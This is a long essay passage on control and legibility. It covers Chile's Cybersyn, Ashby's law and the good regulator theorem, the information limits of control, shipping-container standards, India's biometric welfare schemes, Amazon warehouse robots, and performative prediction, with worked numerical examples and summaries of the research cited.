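Two other parts of the project, an economic simulator and an operations room, never came into regular use. The simulator failed when the team tested it on national statistics. The team blamed the age of the statistics, and the simulator stayed experimental. The operations room had seven chairs facing inward, screens on the walls and, instead of a keyboard, buttons large enough to thump. The team finished a prototype of the room in late December 1972, but it never became operational.

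### Two strikes and a coup

In October 1972 truck owners stopped work, and shopkeepers and professional associations joined them in trying to shut down the economy. Flores set up a command centre with 20 telex machines, which handled about 2,000 messages a day. Officials used the messages to find out which roads were open, where fuel was short and where their trucks were. Gustavo Silva, an energy official at CORFO, credited the network with coordinating 200 loyal trucks to counter the effects of a strike by 40,000 drivers.

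The government survived the strike, but it is hard to say how much the network contributed. Silva and Flores were both looking back on their own work, and Allende brought three senior military officers into his cabinet as part of the settlement. The strike is also weak evidence for cybernetic management, because officials relied on the telex lines and their own judgement, not on the statistical software.

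Afterwards CORFO sent Allende a daily report on production and transport. Its data were several days old, whereas national statistics had previously taken six months to collect. By May 1973 the system included 26.7 percent of the nationalized firms to some degree, and those firms earned half of the sector's revenue.

Truck drivers struck again in August 1973. The network again showed officials which trucks and roads they could use, but officials could not stop opponents from attacking the trucks. By the middle of the month, 20 people had died. On 8 September Allende asked the team to move the operations room to the presidential palace. Three days later the armed forces overthrew him, and he died that afternoon. Officers tried to understand the system, gave up, and dismantled the operations room.

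Cybersyn therefore never had a full test, a point the publisher's description of Medina's book *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011) also makes. Without one, nobody can claim that the system would have worked or count the coup as a failure of its design.

The project showed signs of trouble before the coup. Tomás Kohn, who modelled textile plants for it, wrote in April 1973 that he hadn't seen a single manager who was really motivated by its central idea. Engineers often ignored the workers they had been told to consult. At one appliance maker, work on the system stopped when a sympathetic manager left. Inflation, hoarding and the lack of foreign credit mattered more than anything the indicators measured, and Beer later admitted that his model could not represent the changes under Allende. He had described the system as a way to hand power to workers, but the repressive governments of Brazil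 and South Africa both asked him to build one, evidently because they saw other uses for it.

### Nine disturbances and three responses

Beer's theory relied on the law of requisite variety, which the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Variety here means the number of different states something can be in, and a regulator is any person, rule or device that responds to disturbances to hold an outcome steady.

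Suppose one of nine disturbances hits a factory each day, and its manager can respond in three ways, A, B and C. The letters p to x stand for nine outcomes.

| Disturbance | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **p** | v | s |
| 2 | **q** | w | t |
| 3 | **r** | x | u |
| 4 | s | **p** | v |
| 5 | t | **q** | w |
| 6 | u | **r** | x |
| 7 | v | s | **p** |
| 8 | w | t | **q** |
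| 9 | x | u | **r** |

If the manager chooses the responses in bold, the outcome is always p, q or r. She can't get fewer than three outcomes, because with nine disturbances and three responses, she has to use at least one response for three or more disturbances. No letter appears twice in a column, so those disturbances all lead to different outcomes. In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

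The law assumes that no outcome repeats within a column. If a response gives the same outcome for several disturbances, the manager needs fewer responses. Closing the factory, for instance, results in zero output whatever has gone wrong. The manager also has to know which disturbance has occurred. If she doesn't, and uses A every day, she will get all nine outcomes.

There is a second form of the law for disturbances that are not equally likely. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

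H(X) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that always lands heads has none. Let D be the disturbance, R the response and Z the outcome. Because no column contains repeats, anyone who knows the response and the outcome can work out the disturbance. The response and outcome together must therefore be at least as uncertain as the disturbance:

H(D) ≤ H(R, Z) ≤ H(R) + H(Z)

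and so

H(Z) ≥ H(D) − H(R)

Nine equally likely disturbances have an entropy of 3.17 bits, and three responses used equally often have an entropy of 1.585 bits. At least 1.585 bits of uncertainty therefore remain in the outcome, which is the entropy of three equally likely outcomes.

Neither form of the law accounts for how bad the outcomes are. The outcomes p, q and r could be 99, 100 and 101 tons of cloth, which would not worry the manager, or r could be a fire. Another weakness of the entropy form is that a very rare disturbance adds almost nothing to H(D). A flood like the one that undermined the Low Sill Structure on the Mississippi in 1973 would hardly change H(D), although the engineers there had to plan for such floods.

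### More responses or fewer disturbances

A manager who wants a single outcome can look for more responses or reduce the number of disturbances. With nine responses that suit the nine disturbances, she could always get p. If only disturbances 1, 4 and 7 could still happen, her three existing responses would produce p every time.

The second remedy is to impose legibility. An official in a distant capital can respond in fewer ways than the people he governs can act, so he removes differences that he would otherwise have to respond to. Once the tax office imposed a standard bushel, it no longer had to allow for each village's basket. Foresters who planted only spruce could use one set of instructions for the whole stand. Ashby's law helps to explain why this is so tempting, but it does not show who bears the burden of the change, or whether the lost variety was keeping something else steady,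 as small fires had done in the pine forests of the American West.

The law of requisite variety applies to the variety in the system, not in the records about it. Cyberstride's filter, for example, reduced what CORFO had to read but left the factories as varied as before.

On paper, Beer's design relied mainly on the first remedy. It left most problems to factory managers, who could respond in far more ways than an office in Santiago and had the kind of knowledge Hayek thought no planning board could collect. Benadof's recollection is important because, if the results went straight to CORFO, officials there were trying to run the factories on very little information. If they sorted each of a plant's five indicators into low, normal and high, a daily report could distinguish 243 (3⁵) conditions. A lack of spare parts and a quarrel between supporters of two political parties might still produce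 the same report, although they call for different responses.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

A regulator needs to match its responses to the disturbances, so it seems to need some sort of model of what it regulates. Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to have proved this in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* reports that their paper has been cited more than 1,700 times, but that people debate whether it shows what its title states.

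In Conant and Ashby's setup, the system's state S has a known probability distribution. The regulator chooses a response R, and S and R together determine an outcome Z. They count regulation as successful when the entropy of Z is as low as possible.

If the best possible regulator varies its response to a given state, all the responses it uses must lead to the same outcome. If two of them led to different outcomes, the regulator could use the one with the less common outcome less often and the other more often. This would make the probabilities of the outcomes more unequal, which would lower the entropy, but the best possible regulator already keeps entropy as low as it can be. Since the responses all lead to the same outcome, the regulator can drop all but one of them and do just as well.

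Conant and Ashby showed that the simplest of the best regulators doesn't need to act at random. It can follow a rule that assigns one response to each state, and they call such a rule a model of the system. They acknowledge that other regulators may do equally well without being models, but call these unnecessarily complex.

"Model" usually means much more than that. The rule can assign the same response to every state, so a manager who closes the factory every morning without looking inside would count as a good regulator with a model of the factory. The outcome is always the same, so its entropy is zero, the lowest possible. A commenter on a later post about the theorem gives the similar example of a regulator that could keep the streets clean some of the time, but lets them fill with rubbish because that outcome is more certain. Another commenter replies that Conant and Ashby said openly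 that they were measuring regularity, not goodness. This is a fair defence of the proof, but not of their conclusion that the brain must learn by forming models of its environment. The theorem concerns only how responses depend on states, so it can't show what happens inside a brain or any other regulator.

The first reader quotes the mathematician John Baez, who got stuck on the paper's notation and unstated assumptions and worked out his own guess at what the theorem should be. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth wrote that the paper might have the "most misleading title and summary" of any mathematics paper he had seen.

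### When a regulator does need a model

Wentworth also repaired the theorem. In his version, the regulator receives information at two times. For example, an official reads a long report on the country's roads in the morning and can keep only a short note. In the afternoon she learns what she has to decide. If she knows in advance that the question will be whether to send fuel north or south, the note can just say "north". But if the question could be almost anything about the roads, she needs to write down everything in the report that could affect a decision.

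More exactly, suppose that whenever two reports should lead her to different beliefs about the roads, her best choice would differ on some possible question. The note must then record the probabilities she should assign to the possible states of the roads, and if it contains nothing unnecessary, it records only those. This is much closer to what people mean by a model, and it follows from the variety of tasks rather than from regulation itself. Wentworth's version also allows for imperfect knowledge and for goals other than low entropy. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* keeps low entropy as the goal but also covers a regulator that knows its environment imperfectly.

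Control engineers have an older and narrower result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved for linear systems in the 1970s. Roughly, a feedback controller that cancels a lasting disturbance completely, even when the machine's properties change a little, must contain a process that can generate the same kind of disturbance. For example, if a car's cruise control sets the extra throttle on a long, steady climb in proportion to the current error in speed, the car will always go slightly too slowly, since with no error there would be no extra throttle. If it instead adds up past errors, the total can stay constant once the error is zero and keep the throttle open. The running total models the hill's constant drag, but it contains no information about the shape of the road or the workings of the engine.

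Simple machines can also do well without anything that looks like a model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point to many such cases from artificial life, a field that builds lifelike systems in software and robots. They prove a different theorem, that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. On this account the model depends partly on the observer's interpretation, so we learn less about the machine's parts from finding one than the 1970 slogan suggests.

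In *General agents contain world models*, Richens and colleagues (2025) reach a stronger conclusion about agents that can pursue many goals. Their theorem covers an agent that can see the full state of its environment and comes reasonably close to the best possible chance of success on every goal up to a certain length. They show that an observer can estimate, from the agent's choices alone, how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

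The method resembles offering someone a series of bets. Suppose an agent can send a truck down a road 100 times. For each value of *k*, the experimenter asks whether it prefers to aim for at most *k* successful trips or for more than *k*. If it switches at around *k* = 70, it is acting as if the truck gets through about 70 percent of the time. Longer goals allow more trips and give a more accurate estimate.

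Richens and colleagues also tested agents that violated the theorem's assumption by failing completely at some goals. The model they recovered from these agents still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals on average. But the theorem does not apply to a thermostat or to an agent that looks only one step ahead. It also shows only that the agent's behaviour contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. The range of goals is probably the relevant point for a government. CORFO had to deal with strikes, shortages and sabotage as well as routine production, so it needed a much richer model than keeping a textile mill at its usual output would have required.

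### What a controller gains by looking

The physicist Hugo Touchette and the engineer Seth Lloyd worked out how much a controller can gain from information about the current state of a system. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compare open-loop control, in which the controller acts without looking, with closed-loop or feedback control, in which it looks first. Let X be the state of the system and C the state of the controller. They proved that

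ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X; C)

where ΔH is the reduction in the system's entropy and I(X; C), the mutual information, is how much the controller's reading reduces its uncertainty about the system. Each bit of information is worth at most one extra bit of entropy reduction.

A switch that is equally likely to be at 0 or 1 has one bit of entropy. The controller can leave it alone or flip it. Flipping it without looking doesn't reduce the entropy, because both positions are still equally likely. If the controller looks first, it gets one bit of information and can flip the switch only when it is at 1. The switch then always ends at 0, so the controller has removed the whole bit of entropy.

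Now suppose the sensor is wrong 10 percent of the time. The switch then ends in the wrong position 10 percent of the time, which leaves 0.47 bits of entropy. The controller has removed 0.53 bits, exactly as much information as the faulty sensor provides.

A controller can fall well short of this maximum. If the switch starts at 1 only 10 percent of the time, the same sensor still provides 0.21 bits of information. But a controller that flips the switch whenever the sensor reads 1 leaves it in the wrong position 10 percent of the time, as often as if it had done nothing.

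In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd make clear that ΔH(open) is the best reduction a single action could achieve from any starting probabilities, not just the actual ones. To see why this matters, suppose a machine has four equally likely states, or two bits of entropy. Action A moves states 1 and 2 to state 1 and leaves 3 and 4 alone. Action B moves 3 and 4 to state 1, and sends 1 to 3 and 2 to 4. Without observing the state, the controller can remove only half a bit with either action. If it learns whether the machine is in the first pair or the second, which is one bit, it can choose the right action and always end in state 1. This removes two bits, so one bit of information has improved the result by one and a half bits. This doesn't break the bound, because action A would remove a full bit if the machine were known to be in state 1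 or 2.

Ashby's law follows from this result. When no column of his table contains repeats, using the same response every time can't reduce the uncertainty, so ΔH(open) is zero and any reduction has to come from information about the disturbance. The response can't carry more of this information than its own entropy, H(R), so the reduction can't exceed H(R), which is Ashby's limit.

Touchette and Lloyd's bound shares the main weakness of Ashby's, which is that it treats all uncertainty as equally important. They accept that control involves more than reducing entropy. Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the result to a broader class of cost functions, according to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021).

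If the switch also has a reset button that returns it to 0 from either position, the controller can remove the whole bit of uncertainty without looking. A standard bushel works in much the same way once the tax office can enforce it. A planner who can't gather enough information about a system may therefore be able to make it predictable by force. Touchette and Lloyd point out that when a physical controller acts without information, any entropy it removes from the system has to reappear in the controller or its surroundings. No such law applies to villages, although resetting them also often does harm that the planner doesn't count.

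Chile's government had no such button in either strike. In October 1972 it had 200 trucks that it could send where it liked, so knowing which roads were open was very useful. In August 1973 it had the same kind of information but no effective response to people who attacked the trucks, and a faster network would not have given it one.

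## Shipping containers and biometric welfare payments in India

Germany's spruce forests, the reactor at Three Mile Island and Tanzania's villages are famous because they went wrong. Cases like these can show how simplification fails, but not how often, because few historians write about schemes that worked without incident.

The blogger Scott Alexander praised *Seeing Like a State* in *Book Review* (2017) but raised this objection in a later post on Astral Codex Ten. He worried that critics of top-down planning keep returning to the same three examples: Soviet collective farms, the planned city of Brasília and the New York road builder Robert Moses. He suggested that the book might be a collection of rare "man-bites-dog" cases, which are interesting because they are unusual. In fairness, James Scott told readers that he had picked failures when he subtitled the book *How Certain Schemes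 to Improve the Human Condition Have Failed*.

### Counting only the failures

Statisticians call this problem selection on the outcome, because the writer chooses cases by how they turned out. Suppose a fraction *f* of all schemes fail, and historians write about a fraction *a* of the failures and a fraction *b* of the successes. The share of failures among the schemes in history books is then

F = *fa* / [*fa* + (1 − *f*)*b*]

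If governments try 1,000 schemes and 100 fail, and historians describe half of the failures but only 1 percent of the successes, their books will cover 50 failures and 9 successes. A reader would conclude that about 85 percent of schemes fail, when only 10 percent do.

The selection of cases also makes it harder to find causes, as it does with Scott's four conditions for disaster, because most successful schemes probably relied on registers and standard units too.

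Common weights and measures are an obvious success. A litre is now the same in Paris and Précy-sous-Thil, so nobody needs a conversion table to compare grain prices in the two places. Time zones and standard screw threads work so well that most people never think about them.

A list of successes has the same flaw, since people forget the standards that lost out. The shipping container, probably the best-known success, shows that a worldwide standard can last, but not that most do. Randomized experiments are better evidence because researchers choose the places to compare before they know the results.

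### Boxes that did not fit

In the early 1950s, dockworkers loaded most general cargo piece by piece, and a ship often spent about as long in port as at sea. In 1956 Malcom McLean, who had made his money in trucking, sent 58 truck-sized boxes from Newark to Houston on a converted tanker. His company estimated that loading them cost about 16 cents a ton, compared with nearly $6 a ton for loose cargo. The estimate covered only loading, and the new method also required boxes, cranes and special ships, so the saving on a whole journey was much smaller. But a ship that could unload in hours instead of days could make more voyages a year.

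At first each company chose a container size to suit its own routes. McLean's company used 35-foot containers, while Matson, which sailed between California and Hawaii, used 24-foot ones. A ship built for one size could not carry the other efficiently, and lifting gear made for one company's containers might not grip another's. A port that bought cranes for the wrong size risked wasting its money.

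Committees of shipping companies, truckers, railways and government officials argued about sizes for years. In the mid-1960s the International Organization for Standardization settled on lengths of 10, 20, 30 and 40 feet, so that two short boxes could replace a long one. Neither McLean's length nor Matson's was on the list. The members also agreed on a standard metal fitting for the corners, where cranes grip the box and locks hold it to a truck or the box below. McLean's company helped by letting others use its patented design.

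### The effect on trade

World trade grew quickly after the 1960s, but tariffs also fell and many countries got richer. Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller (2016), in *Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade*, tried to isolate the container's contribution using trade records for individual products from 1962 to 1990. Countries opened their first container facilities in different years, and some goods fit in containers much better than others. In simplified form, the method was to compare two differences, as in the study of national identity in Tanzania. If two countries adopt containers, and trade between them then doubles in goods that suit containers but grows by only 40 percent in goods that don't, the estimated effect of containers is a 43 percent rise (2/1.4 = 1.43).

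Bernhofen and colleagues found that containers had effects on trade that they call economically large, both when countries adopted them and cumulatively over later years. Their design is more convincing than a graph of rising trade, but countries did not adopt containers at random. A country that expected to export more manufactured goods had a good reason to build a container port early. Governments were also cutting tariffs on manufactured goods, many of which fit in containers. The evidence that containers increased trade is therefore stronger than the evidence for any exact estimate of the increase.

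### A standard outside and freedom inside

A crane operator has to find the corners of a box but doesn't need to know whether it holds coffee or televisions. Knowing how to pack fragile or awkward goods is left to the people who ship them. In terms of Ashby's law, the container standard reduces the variety of objects the crane must lift without reducing the variety of goods people can ship. The foresters, by contrast, removed variety from the forest itself, including the plants and insects that helped keep it healthy.

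The standard also allows exceptions. The same cranes can lift refrigerated containers, tanks inside container-sized frames, and open platforms for machinery too tall for a box. Grain and oil still mostly travel in ships designed for bulk cargo.

Shipping containers made the movement of goods easier to plan, but they made the goods themselves less legible to the state, because a closed steel box is hard for customs officers to inspect. Dockworkers handling loose cargo saw what was in it, and sometimes stole it. An officer at a container port usually sees only the box and the shipper's list of its contents.

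### Dockworkers and old ports

Much of the saving came from replacing dockworkers with machines. On the Pacific coast of the United States, the dockworkers' union agreed in 1960 to let employers mechanize in return for money for pensions and guaranteed wages. The New York union later won its members a guaranteed yearly income, even when there was no work. These agreements protected existing dockworkers, but there were far fewer jobs for the next generation.

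The old ports did worse. A container terminal needs deep water and a lot of open land. The piers of Manhattan and Brooklyn were short of land, so ships moved across the harbour to New Jersey. London's docks closed one after another between the late 1960s and 1981, and nearby factories and warehouses lost their main reason for being there. The unions could bargain over the change, unlike the Tanzanian farmers whom soldiers moved into villages, but shopkeepers near the docks had nobody to bargain for them. The trade estimates don't include these losses.

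### Smartcards in Andhra Pradesh

India's employment scheme guarantees every rural household 100 days of paid work a year. In the state of Andhra Pradesh, workers used to collect their pay from post offices. Many gave their documents to the official who ran the worksite, and he withdrew the cash for them. If a woman had earned 100 rupees, he could report 150 and give her 90, taking 50 from taxpayers and 10 from her. He could also claim pay for people who had done no work or didn't exist.

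The state introduced a biometric card, the Smartcard, and hired banks to manage the payments. A local woman employed through the bank brought the cash to the village. The recipient put her card in a machine, which selected one of her ten fingers at random to scan and compared the scan with the record on the card. She then got her money and a printed receipt.

In *Building State Capacity* (2016), Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar studied the rollout in eight districts with 19 million people. The state agreed to let a lottery decide the order in which subdistricts got the cards. The economists compared 112 subdistricts scheduled to get them early with 45 scheduled to get them last. After two years they had survey data on 8,114 households. By then only about half of the payments in the early group went to people with cards. The comparison includes places the cards hadn't reached, so it measures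 what the government achieved in practice.

These are the main results for the employment scheme:

| | Without Smartcards | Change where the state introduced them |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collect a payment | 112 minutes | 22 minutes less |
| Wait between work and pay | 34 days | 5.8 to 10 days less |
| Average gap between a worker's wait and the local median | 12 days | 2.5 to 4.7 days less |
| Households with work during the study period | 42% | 7.1 percentage points more |
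| Estimated share of funds lost | 30.7% | 12.7 percentage points less |

Workers' pay therefore came sooner and on a more predictable date, which matters to a family that has to buy food on credit. Household earnings from the scheme rose by 24 percent, although the government spent no more on it.

The estimate of the funds lost is less certain than the others. Households had an average of 1.9 job cards, so the economists had to adjust the official figures before comparing them with what people said they had received. After the adjustment, the fall in losses is not quite statistically significant by the usual standards (*p* = 0.11). The rise in earnings doesn't depend on the adjustment.

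Most of the gain seems to have come from people whose names officials had been using to claim money without giving them work. Once such a person had a biometric card, officials could no longer collect her pay without her knowledge. They apparently gave her work instead, since budget limits made it hard to invent more claims elsewhere. The share of job cards with payments on record but no money received fell by about a third, from 26 percent.

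The state also used Smartcards for pensions, which worked fairly well already. Losses there fell by 2.8 percentage points, or about half.

Fingerprints explain only part of the improvement. In villages that had switched to the new system, payments sped up just as much for people without cards, so bringing the cash to the village probably mattered more for speed than the fingerprint check. Losses fell only among people with cards. Cards were not assigned at random, so people who got them may have differed from those who didn't.

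Muralidharan and colleagues put the cost of the new system for the employment scheme at $4 million in the study area. They valued the time workers saved at $4.5 million and the yearly reduction in losses at $38.5 million. Among workers who had used or enrolled in the new system, 90 percent preferred it to the old one, though 60 percent worried that the machine might not work. The economists found no group that was worse off on average, but particular people could still have been harmed, such as someone whose card kept failing.

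### Food rations in Jharkhand

In Jharkhand, a poorer state, the government introduced stricter identity checks for subsidized food, requiring families to confirm their identity at local ration shops through Aadhaar, India's national biometric ID. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) studied the changes in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, using randomized and natural experiments. Corruption fell, but between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate recipients lost their benefits at some point.

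The three economists' 2020 working paper examines two steps separately. The state first introduced fingerprint checks in a randomized rollout across areas with 15 million recipients. The checks alone did not reduce losses. They made collecting food slightly more costly for the average recipient, and people who had not previously registered an ID received 10 percent less. The state later began using the machines' records to decide how much grain to send. Losses then fell sharply, but families also received less food. This second step was not randomized, so the cause of those changes is less certain.

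The fingerprint checks may have failed to reduce losses because they addressed the wrong kind of theft. In *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs* (2022), Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar distinguish identity fraud, in which someone claims another person's benefit, from quantity fraud, in which a dealer keeps part of a real customer's ration. A fingerprint check can prevent identity fraud, but a dealer can scan a customer's finger correctly and still hand over too little grain.

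Even a low error rate can exclude many people. Suppose 1,000 families are entitled to a monthly ration, and a biometric check wrongly rejects 2 percent of them each month. Over a year, 240 rations are lost. If the failures are independent, about 215 families lose at least one ration (1 − 0.98¹² = 21.5 percent). If the same families are rejected every month, only 20 lose any rations, but they lose all 12.

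Some failures probably recur among the same people, because age and manual work wear down fingerprints. The Wire, an Indian news site, describes Sukra Oram, an 82-year-old woman who had enrolled in Aadhaar but could no longer pass the fingerprint check after her hands changed with age. She died without recovering her benefits. A case like hers would barely affect a national error rate.

### Why the results differed

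In Andhra Pradesh, people without a card could still get their money if the agent checked their papers and recorded the payment by hand. The economists first saw this as a loophole, and it may explain why the share of job cards held by nonexistent households stayed at about 11 percent. They later came to think it had kept genuine recipients from being denied payment. The state had accepted some fraud to avoid turning away people entitled to the money.

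The food programme also officially had a fallback, a one-time password sent to a mobile phone, but few families had a phone that was always available and correctly linked to their Aadhaar record. The fingerprint check also needed an internet connection, whereas in Andhra Pradesh the machine compared the fingerprint with a record on the card. Muralidharan and colleagues report that families in Jharkhand needed several trips to collect their food.

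The two states also differed in what recipients gained in return for the extra check. Workers in Andhra Pradesh no longer had to travel to a post office, while families in Jharkhand went to the same kind of shop as before and could now also be turned away for failing the check. This fits the economists' advice to put the recipient's experience ahead of savings for the government.

But the two programmes differed in other ways. Andhra Pradesh was comparatively well run, and its senior officials gave the project a lot of attention. The state had also begun the project in 2006, but it went badly in the eight study districts, and the state restarted it there in 2010 after solving many of the problems elsewhere. Each experiment measured what happened in its own state, but neither was designed to explain why the results differed. A better test would allow manual overrides only in some randomly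 chosen ration shops.

### When a standard can last

The evidence is strongest for allowing exceptions, since both the container and the Smartcard worked while people could still use other methods. A narrow scope seems to help too. The container standard covers the outside of the box, and a fingerprint can confirm who someone is but not whether she is poor or has received her full ration. Aadhaar's success has encouraged officials to use it much more widely. Muralidharan and colleagues counted 183 central government schemes that used it, along with 301 uses by the states. In 2018 India's Supreme Court allowed the government to require it for welfare benefits and taxes but barred private companies from demanding it, though some still have.

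The main evidence for feedback comes from 2013, when Andhra Pradesh almost cancelled the Smartcards because local officials, who were losing money because of the cards, kept passing on anecdotes about problems. The state kept the system partly because the economists' survey showed that recipients strongly preferred it. The survey helped because it gave the state feedback from the people collecting the money and not only from the officials who handled it. The economists now recommend measuring recipients' experience as it happens, so that the state can find and correct wrongful exclusions quickly.

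There is less evidence that a standard needs to let people return to the old method. Containers succeeded even though a port that has rebuilt its quays for them can't easily go back to loading sacks by hand. Shipping companies could wait years to see whether the investment paid off, but a family that loses its food ration can't wait that long for the state to correct the mistake. The Smartcard programme could fall back on a paper list of recipients, which cost very little to keep.

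## Digital platforms and warehouses that shape what they predict

A port crane can lift almost any container because all containers have the same corner fittings. Amazon's warehouse robots rely on similarly simplified surroundings. Online platforms affect people more directly, because the software that predicts what someone will click usually also selects what they see.

### Floors built for robots

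In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), the economist David Autor describes two ways to automate work that people do by judgement and feel. Engineers can have a machine learn the work from examples, or they can simplify the surroundings until a machine with very limited abilities can do the work. Cars, for instance, work poorly on rough ground, so people have levelled and paved a good deal of land.

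Another of Autor's examples is Kiva Systems, a robot maker that Amazon bought in 2012. In an ordinary warehouse, workers walk the aisles to find each item. In a Kiva warehouse, wheeled robots carry whole shelves to workers who stay in one place. The robots need a flat floor with markers to steer by, shelves of a standard design, and no people in the way. The robots can't pick individual items off the shelves, so the workers do that.

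Amazon now has more than a million robots, according to Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026). Some newer ones depend less on a simplified warehouse floor. Proteus can move around people, and Vulcan, a robotic arm, has touch sensors. But Amazon does not plan to use Vulcan more widely until 2027, and many of its mobile robots still work in areas closed to staff.

The company says its robot traffic software has cut the robots' travel time by 10 percent. It also says goods move 25 percent faster through its new automated site in Shreveport, Louisiana, than through its other warehouses, as Futurism's *Warehouse Pigs* reports. Some of that gain may come from other features of the new building.

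Warehouse robots can also speed up the work people do. Carrier Management (2020) cites an investigation by the news organization Reveal, which found that Amazon expected workers to handle about 100 items an hour in conventional warehouses and up to 400 in robotic ones. The rate is higher partly because workers no longer spend that time walking, but the remaining work is more repetitive.

### Fewer severe injuries and more strains

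*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) compares injuries at Amazon's robotic and conventional warehouses. Its data include records from more than 150 sites between 2016 and 2019, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026). The robotic sites had 40 percent fewer severe injuries, such as broken bones, which cause people to miss work. They had 77 percent more non-severe injuries, such as sprains and repetitive strain, which often lead to lighter duties. If a conventional site had four injuries of each kind per 100 workers, a robotic site would have 2.4 severe and 7.1 non-severe injuries, raising the total from 8 to 9.5.

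The fall makes sense because robots take over heavy lifting and long walks. The team attributes the rise at least partly to the faster pace. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) reports that the rise was sharpest in busy periods such as the winter holidays. In online posts the team analysed, workers at robotic sites called the job less exhausting, but some reported targets two to three times higher than those at conventional sites. Robotic and conventional sites may differ in other ways, so the comparison can't prove that the robots caused the whole difference.

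Reveal had looked at the same years and found that serious injuries were more common at robotic sites, according to the Strategic Organizing Center's *Amazon’s ‘Safe’ New Robot Won’t Fix Its Worker Injury Problem*. The findings probably conflict because they use different definitions. If "serious" includes injuries that lead to lighter duties, a site can have more serious injuries but fewer severe ones.

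Amazon and its critics also choose different definitions and starting years. Amazon reports that its worldwide rate of injuries needing more than first aid fell by 43 percent in the six years to 2025, and that its rate of injuries causing missed work fell by 70 percent. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, calculates in *Failure to Deliver* (2025) that the company's overall US rate fell by only about 10 percent between 2020 and 2024. But 2020 was an unusually safe year. According to a Senate investigation that the coalition cites, injuries dropped sharply that year after Amazon eased production pressure because of the pandemic, which suggests that the pace of work affects injury rates.

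The coalition's figures show that injuries causing missed work fell from 2.6 to 1.2 per 100 US workers over those four years, while injuries leading to light duty rose from 3.3 to 4.5. This resembles the pattern Burtch and colleagues found, but the figures don't separate robotic sites from conventional ones. The same changes would appear if managers had begun giving injured workers light duty instead of sending them home. Amazon says that in 2022 its robotic sites had lower rates of both kinds of injury it reports. If that comparison is fair, the newer robotic sites may be safer than those of 2016 to 2019.

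### Forecasts that move their targets

A company can physically control a warehouse floor, but a forecast can also change what it predicts simply because people act on it. If a bank charges a borrower more interest because it predicts she is likely to default, the higher payments make default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) use this example in *Performative Prediction* and call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome being predicted. The idea is close to the Lucas critique, except that people respond to a prediction rather than a policy.

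Machine-learning engineers usually assume that a model's data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues instead let the data depend on the model. If a model has parameters θ, let D(θ) be the distribution of cases that arise once people use it, and let ℓ be the penalty for errors. The performative risk, or average penalty in use, is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], where *Z* comes from D(θ)

The parameters θ appear twice because they determine both the forecasts and the data engineers use to score those forecasts. An engineer can therefore reduce the risk by making better forecasts or by making the world easier to forecast.

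Engineers retrain the model on new data when its accuracy slips. If retraining reaches a model that is the best one for the data that result from its own use, further retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, and prove that retraining reaches one if the penalty for errors has a suitable shape and the data do not shift too much when the model changes.

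If people respond strongly enough to a prediction, retraining the model on the results may never settle. Suppose a traffic app forecasts a jam with probability *f*, and so many drivers respond that the true probability becomes 1 − *f*. If the app starts at 0.2, the true probability is 0.8. If it is then retrained to forecast 0.8, the true probability becomes 0.2, and further retraining moves the forecast back and forth between the two values forever.

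### When the stable forecast is the worst one

Now imagine a music service that predicts the probability *f* that a song will be a hit and promotes the song accordingly. Its forecast changes the true probability to

*p* = 0.1 + 0.8*f*

If the service starts with a forecast of 20 percent, 26 percent of such songs become hits. When it retrains and forecasts 26 percent, the share rises to 30.8 percent. Each round moves the forecast a fifth of the remaining distance to 50 percent, where it equals the true probability.

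The expected squared error is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = 0.1 + 0.6*f*(1 − *f*)

This is largest at *f* = 0.5, where honest retraining settles. The table compares this service with one whose forecasts have less influence (*p* = 0.35 + 0.3*f*).

| Forecast | True probability, strong influence | Squared error, strong influence | True probability, weak influence | Squared error, weak influence |
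|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.10 | 35% | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.10 | 65% | 0.35 |

When the service has little influence over whether a song succeeds, the honest forecast is also the most accurate. When its influence is strong, it can cut its error from 0.25 to 0.1 by declaring every song a certain flop or a certain hit, because its promotion then makes that forecast more likely to come true. The gain comes from controlling the outcome, since the service has learned nothing more about the songs.

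An auditor could detect this by checking whether events happen as often as the service predicts. At *f* = 0, the service gives songs no chance of becoming hits, yet one in ten does. An auditor who looked only at average error would prefer the extreme forecasts. Average error is also the same whether every song is a near-certain flop or a near-certain hit, a difference that would matter a great deal to musicians. Similarly, a bank that made nearly all of its borrowers default would have the same average error as one that made nearly all of them repay.

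Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that this can happen more generally, and that the stable model can be worse than the best one by any amount. Applied to squared error in the music example, their results show that the error curve is bowl-shaped when the influence (the number that multiplies *f*) is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, retraining still converges, but it may converge to the worst possible forecast.

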